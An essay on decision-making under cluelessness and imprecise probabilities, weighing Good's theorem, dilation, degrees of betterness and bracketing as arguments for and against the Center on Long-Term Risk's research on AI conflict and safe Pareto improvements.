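A famous argument for learning before deciding comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone with precise probabilities. Let *a* be an action, *U*(*a*) its utility and *X* the result of an investigation. Without the investigation, the person can at best choose the action with the largest expected utility, E[*U*(*a*)]. With it, they can wait for *X* and choose the action with the largest expected utility given that result, E[*U*(*a*) | *X*]. They could always ignore the result and choose the action they would have chosen without it, so on average they do at least as well.

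In the running example, intervening now is worth 40 to someone who puts the probability of a good state at 0.7. An investigation with an accuracy of 0.8 raises this to 50, because they will hold back if the answer is "bad". If the accuracy is only 0.6, they would still think the state was 61% likely to be good after hearing "bad", so they would intervene whatever the answer was and get the same 40. Following the answer blindly would be worth only 30.

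Good's theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise probabilities because of dilation, which means that new information can widen a range of probabilities whatever the information turns out to be. A commenter in the *Cluelessness Critiques Week* thread mentions this and adds that some people with imprecise probabilities may have to pay to avoid free knowledge.

A fair coin has landed out of sight. A bettor is offered a bet that pays 12 units on heads and loses 10 on tails, so its expected value is 6 − 5 = +1. Before accepting, the bettor can find out for free whether the coin "matches" the state of the world, meaning it shows heads in a good state or tails in a bad one. The state is independent of the coin and is good with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

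- If the two match, heads is exactly as likely as a good state, so its probability is now 0.3 to 0.7.
- If they don't match, heads is exactly as likely as a bad state, so its probability is again 0.3 to 0.7.

Whichever answer they get, the value of the bet now ranges from −3.4 to +5.4, so a cautious person who accepts only bets that are clearly better than nothing will turn it down. They would have done better to pay half a unit not to hear the answer. They could also have resolved beforehand to take the bet regardless, a plan worth +1 under every admissible probability. But people today can't easily hold successors to such a plan.

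The running example doesn't have this problem. With an accuracy of 0.8, the successor will put the probability of a good state between 63% and 90% after hearing "good", and between 10% and 37% after hearing "bad". Both ranges are narrower than the original 30% to 70%, and neither includes 50%, so the successor knows what to do. With an accuracy of 0.6, the answer "good" leaves a range of 39% to 78%, which includes 50%, so the successor still has no clear choice.

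Dilation therefore shows that learning can go wrong, but it is probably not the main obstacle to preparing successors. A more serious problem is that Good's theorem assumes the information is free, the person who receives it makes the decision with the same aims, and obtaining it has no side effects. Research for successors costs money, the people who use it may have other aims, and its side effects are what DiGiovanni is worried about.

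### Whether successors would approve

The same commenter doubts that learning could be as bad a bet as acting at random. Learning is useful for almost any goal, and the commenter asks why benefiting everyone would be an exception. If impartial altruists can't tell whether to learn, perhaps an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips couldn't either, which seems odd.

As with the sandwich, DiGiovanni thinks the scale of the goal makes the difference, because an impartial altruist has to count everything that the learning leads to. This answers the question but has uncomfortable consequences. A participant, Vasco, asked whether, on impartial grounds, it is better to give the 100 people most likely to reduce uncertainty about which actions are better $10 million that would otherwise pay for torture than to kill them. DiGiovanni still saw no justified impartial preference, but held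 that it is very difficult to deny that people should prefer the grants all things considered. Anyone who thinks impartial concern must be part of what makes the killing wrong will see this as a reason to reject the argument. DiGiovanni answers that people can't perceive an action's total consequences directly, so a strong intuition about such a case may come from other moral commitments.

Another reply appeals to deference. If someone with your values and better information would prefer an option, that seems to be a reason for you to prefer it too. In a summary of the debate, DiGiovanni reports that Hare (2010) and Tarsney and colleagues (2025) object that treating options as incomparable violates very plausible principles of this kind. In the coin example, for instance, the bettor prefers the bet today while knowing that tomorrow's better-informed self will have no such preference, whatever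 it learns.

DiGiovanni answers that such principles don't tell people which option has better expected consequences in their actual situation, or why. That seems right about research for successors. Successors would surely prefer accurate information to inaccurate information, but well-meaning successors might still wish the research hadn't happened if it had attracted reckless engineers. To know whether they would be glad it happened, given everything it led to, people today would have to predict its side effects, which deference was supposed to let them avoid.

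The last reply is that successors could repair the damage. DiGiovanni associates Michael St. Jules with a version of this idea, in which people hedge against the risks they create now by making their successors better able to deal with them. If successors could undo every bad side effect while the window is open, which is half the time, expected harm would fall from 5 units to 2.5. Research with a gain of 5 would then be clearly worthwhile, but selective sharing, with a gain as low as 0.9 after allowing for leaks, could still do more harm than good.

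Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that no harm is permanent. DiGiovanni objects that some harm may be irreversible by the time successors know how to fix it, and that the attempt to empower people with the right values may itself fail. An AI's early binding commitment is an obvious example of irreversible harm. The related approach in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* is to look for a combination of projects that is better than doing nothing under every plausible view. If one project does well in the circumstances where another does badly, the pair may be safer than either. But people can only choose a second project to offset risks they have identified.

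Some critics of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most morally, reject the strategy of preserving options entirely. They call unawareness *determinative* when whether an action is good or bad depends mainly on possibilities the person hasn't conceived of. In their view, preserving options is good only if future people use them well enough to make up for any harm done in preserving them. They add that anyone clueless about whether humanity's survival is good overall has no reason to think empowering future people is good either.

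That last step seems too quick. A person may have no idea whether it is good for future people to exist and still think that those who will exist anyway should understand what they are doing. But this reply works only if the preparation has little effect on who survives and what they value, and we can hardly assume that of research meant to prevent catastrophic wars between AIs.

### Coin tosses and degrees of betterness

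The competition's best-placed entries mostly dispute the rule for comparing options. Thornley's entry makes the most precise challenge, using an example with two sets of probabilities and three actions. Action A is worth +10 under one set and −10 under the other, B is worth the reverse, and C is worth −1 under both. Neither A nor B is better than C under both sets, so DiGiovanni's rule can't exclude C by comparing it with either. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth 0 under both sets, which is better than C. Impartial reasons can therefore favour one choice over another. Thornley concludes that people should avoid actions like C and choose an action that is uniquely best under at least one set of probabilities.

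With the earlier figures for leaks, selective sharing passes this test. It is better than a coin toss between sharing widely and doing no research, however harmful a leak would be. It is the best of the three options if a leak would do more than about 31 units of harm. An unknown side effect of research may make doing no research best under some probabilities, but selective sharing can remain best under others, so the research is permissible under this test but not required.

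According to Aldred and Tremlett's report of the results, Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thought the argument was "really neat" but that coming out best under one set of probabilities was only weak support for an action. For example, someone might find that staying at a fairly responsible AI company is uniquely best under one set and terrible under another. Clifton also doubted that people can identify such actions in practice, and that they are required to prefer a coin toss.

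Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, argues in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) that whether one option is better than another is a matter of degree. Suppose an option is much better under 999 sets of probabilities and slightly worse under one. DiGiovanni's rule treats this the same as an even split. Vinding suggests several alternatives, without fully endorsing any of them. In one, the degree to which one option is better than another is the difference between the midpoints of their ranges, divided by the average width of the two ranges.

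Selective sharing with the side effect has a range of −4.1 to +7.1. Dividing the midpoint, 1.5, by half the width, 5.6, gives a score of about 0.27 for the degree to which the research is better than doing nothing. Sharing widely scores 0. In the most favourable version of the example, where successors are certain to be able to act, the score is 2. A score above 1 means the whole range lies above zero. Vinding thinks quiet capacity building does well by such measures because the arguments for it are stronger than those against it, and much of its value lies in letting people act on considerations nobody is aware of yet.

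Clifton's main technical objection is that adding the same background effects to both options can reverse the result. Vinding gives an example with four sets of probabilities:

| | Values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| A with the background effects | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with the background effects | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

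The background effects add the same values, −1, −1, 1 and 1, to both options, yet A has the better range before they are added and B has the better range afterwards. Vinding replies that this may be acceptable because the comparison is about total outcomes. It would be awkward for research on AI conflict, though, since the verdict could change with events that the research does not influence.

DiGiovanni raises the broader difficulty that the ends of the ranges are themselves vague. Selective sharing scores above zero in the running example because the side effect is assumed to range from −5 to +5. If it ranged from −7 to +3, the total would run from −6.1 to +5.1, and its midpoint would be −0.5. Vinding's method would then favour doing nothing, and we have no evidence to decide which of these ranges to use. In the comments on Vinding's essay, DiGiovanni calls it very plausible that capacity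 building has large unintended effects on events that lock in the future, and so is no more robust than trying to influence those events directly. Vinding accepts that such effects are likely, but thinks they weaken the justification for a comparison without removing it.

This disagreement is partly about what people may do with weak evidence. Vinding would count even a slight improvement as raising an option's degree of betterness, while DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can say where that degree starts. For research on AI conflict, a defensible estimate of the worst side effects would help resolve the disagreement more than a new formula would.

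*The Learning Trap* (2026) simulates agents who decide in different ways, to move the debate beyond intuitions. DiGiovanni grants that an agent who explores first and then uses what it learns can outperform one who stays with the familiar, if it lives long enough. But nobody knows how long real decision-makers have, and exploring may do harm before it helps. The same difficulty applies to AI conflict, since nobody knows how long it will remain possible to intervene.

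### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Another response is to leave out the consequences one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé 2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises on its research page, develops two versions of this idea. In *bottom-up bracketing*, one asks what would be best for each individual, leaves out those for whom there is no clear answer, and adds up the effects on the rest. In *top-down bracketing*, one looks for the largest groups whose total welfare one can judge and chooses what is best for those groups.

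Suppose an action makes Ann 1 unit worse off. It also affects Ben by some unknown amount between −10 and +10, and gives Cal 3 units minus whatever it gives Ben. It is unclear whether the action is good for Ben or for Cal, so bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside and implies that the action should not be taken, because it harms Ann. But Ben and Cal together gain exactly 3 units, so the group gains 2, and top-down bracketing implies that the action should be taken.

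Bottom-up bracketing may seem wrong because, as this example shows, it can reject an action that leaves the group better off however things turn out. An entrant writing as Impartial Partially, who shared second prize with Vinding, still defends it on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individuals and only Ann has a clear complaint. DiGiovanni, who was also a judge, moved somewhat towards this view but remains pessimistic about whether the best-motivated versions of bracketing will guide decisions. Both versions can also rank options in a circle, although Kollin and colleagues argue that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices prevents anyone from exploiting this.

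Bracketing does little to justify research for successors. It sets aside people rather than individual effects, so we can't count the gain in accuracy and ignore the unknown side effects. The future people who would benefit from better decisions about AI conflict would also suffer from the side effects, and if nobody can say whether the research is good for them, they are all set aside. That leaves mostly those whom the research affects in the near term, such as the researchers themselves and anyone who would otherwise have benefited from the money. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours improving the near future over the far future, so the money would probably go to something like medicine. Top-down bracketing could support the research if its side effects were known to balance out across a large group, but there is no evidence that they do.

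In *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* (2026), Ville Kokko argues that people should act on the consequences they can assess, since nobody can base a choice on those they can't. Kokko admits that nobody can prove that gaining knowledge has better total consequences, but thinks it may be the better bet because it might extend the range of consequences people can assess. The argument resembles a common answer to doubts about whether the future will be like the past, which is that people can learn only if it is, so they may as well act on that assumption.

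DiGiovanni objects to this general approach because there are many ways to divide up consequences. A supporter could count only better decisions, while an opponent could count only the engineers drawn into building commitment technology. Kokko answers that we should count only effects whose likelihood we can meaningfully estimate. This rules out some special pleading, but it may also rule out the main benefit, because nobody has measured how much the research would improve a successor's accuracy, and the decisions in question concern AIs that don't exist yet. Kokko's argument better supports work with a near-term result that people can check, such as finding out which training methods make models spiteful.

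### How the Center justifies its work

DiGiovanni leads the research agenda on SPIs while arguing that nobody is justified in preferring any action on impartial grounds. A 2025 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page states that the center aims to account for this problem in practice by choosing interventions that still seem to do more good than harm given how little anyone knows about the distant future. The post also describes SPIs as an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, but acknowledges that AIs may not adopt them.

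The description seems fair if it means that SPIs that leave demands unchanged avoid some familiar ways of backfiring once AIs use them. But research on SPIs has its own effects on what researchers work on, what companies worry about and what adversaries learn, so the research isn't necessarily robust even if the SPI is.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has tried to address this uncertainty. Its *2025 Plans* announced strategic readiness, a research agenda on when and how interventions reliably reduce the risk of astronomical suffering from powerful AI. In its annual review, the Center (2025) said this work provides tools for judging whether interventions, including its own research on SPIs and AI personas, would reduce that risk or make things worse. It sought $400,000 to expand in 2026, partly to hire one researcher for this agenda and one to three for experiments on personas.

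Studying whether one's own work might backfire is sensible, but it is also a form of capacity building, so DiGiovanni's criticism applies to it too. The 2025 plans also included building a reputation and working relationships with AI companies, safety researchers and government institutes. Under DiGiovanni's classification, this looks more like high-footprint than low-footprint work, and it is harder to defend on the grounds that its side effects are small.

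DiGiovanni's argument concerns only impartial comparisons of total consequences, so it leaves room for other reasons to do the research. The June 2026 summary contrasts two people who work on AI risk. One believes that the work is good on balance. The other has no idea whether a perfectly informed version of themselves would favour it, but continues because nobody has offered anything better. They may behave identically, but DiGiovanni thinks that admitting this ignorance makes people more open to a better option. That attitude is consistent with leading research on SPIs, but it is a weaker basis for the work than the Center's stated aim, because it doesn't imply that the research looks net-positive.
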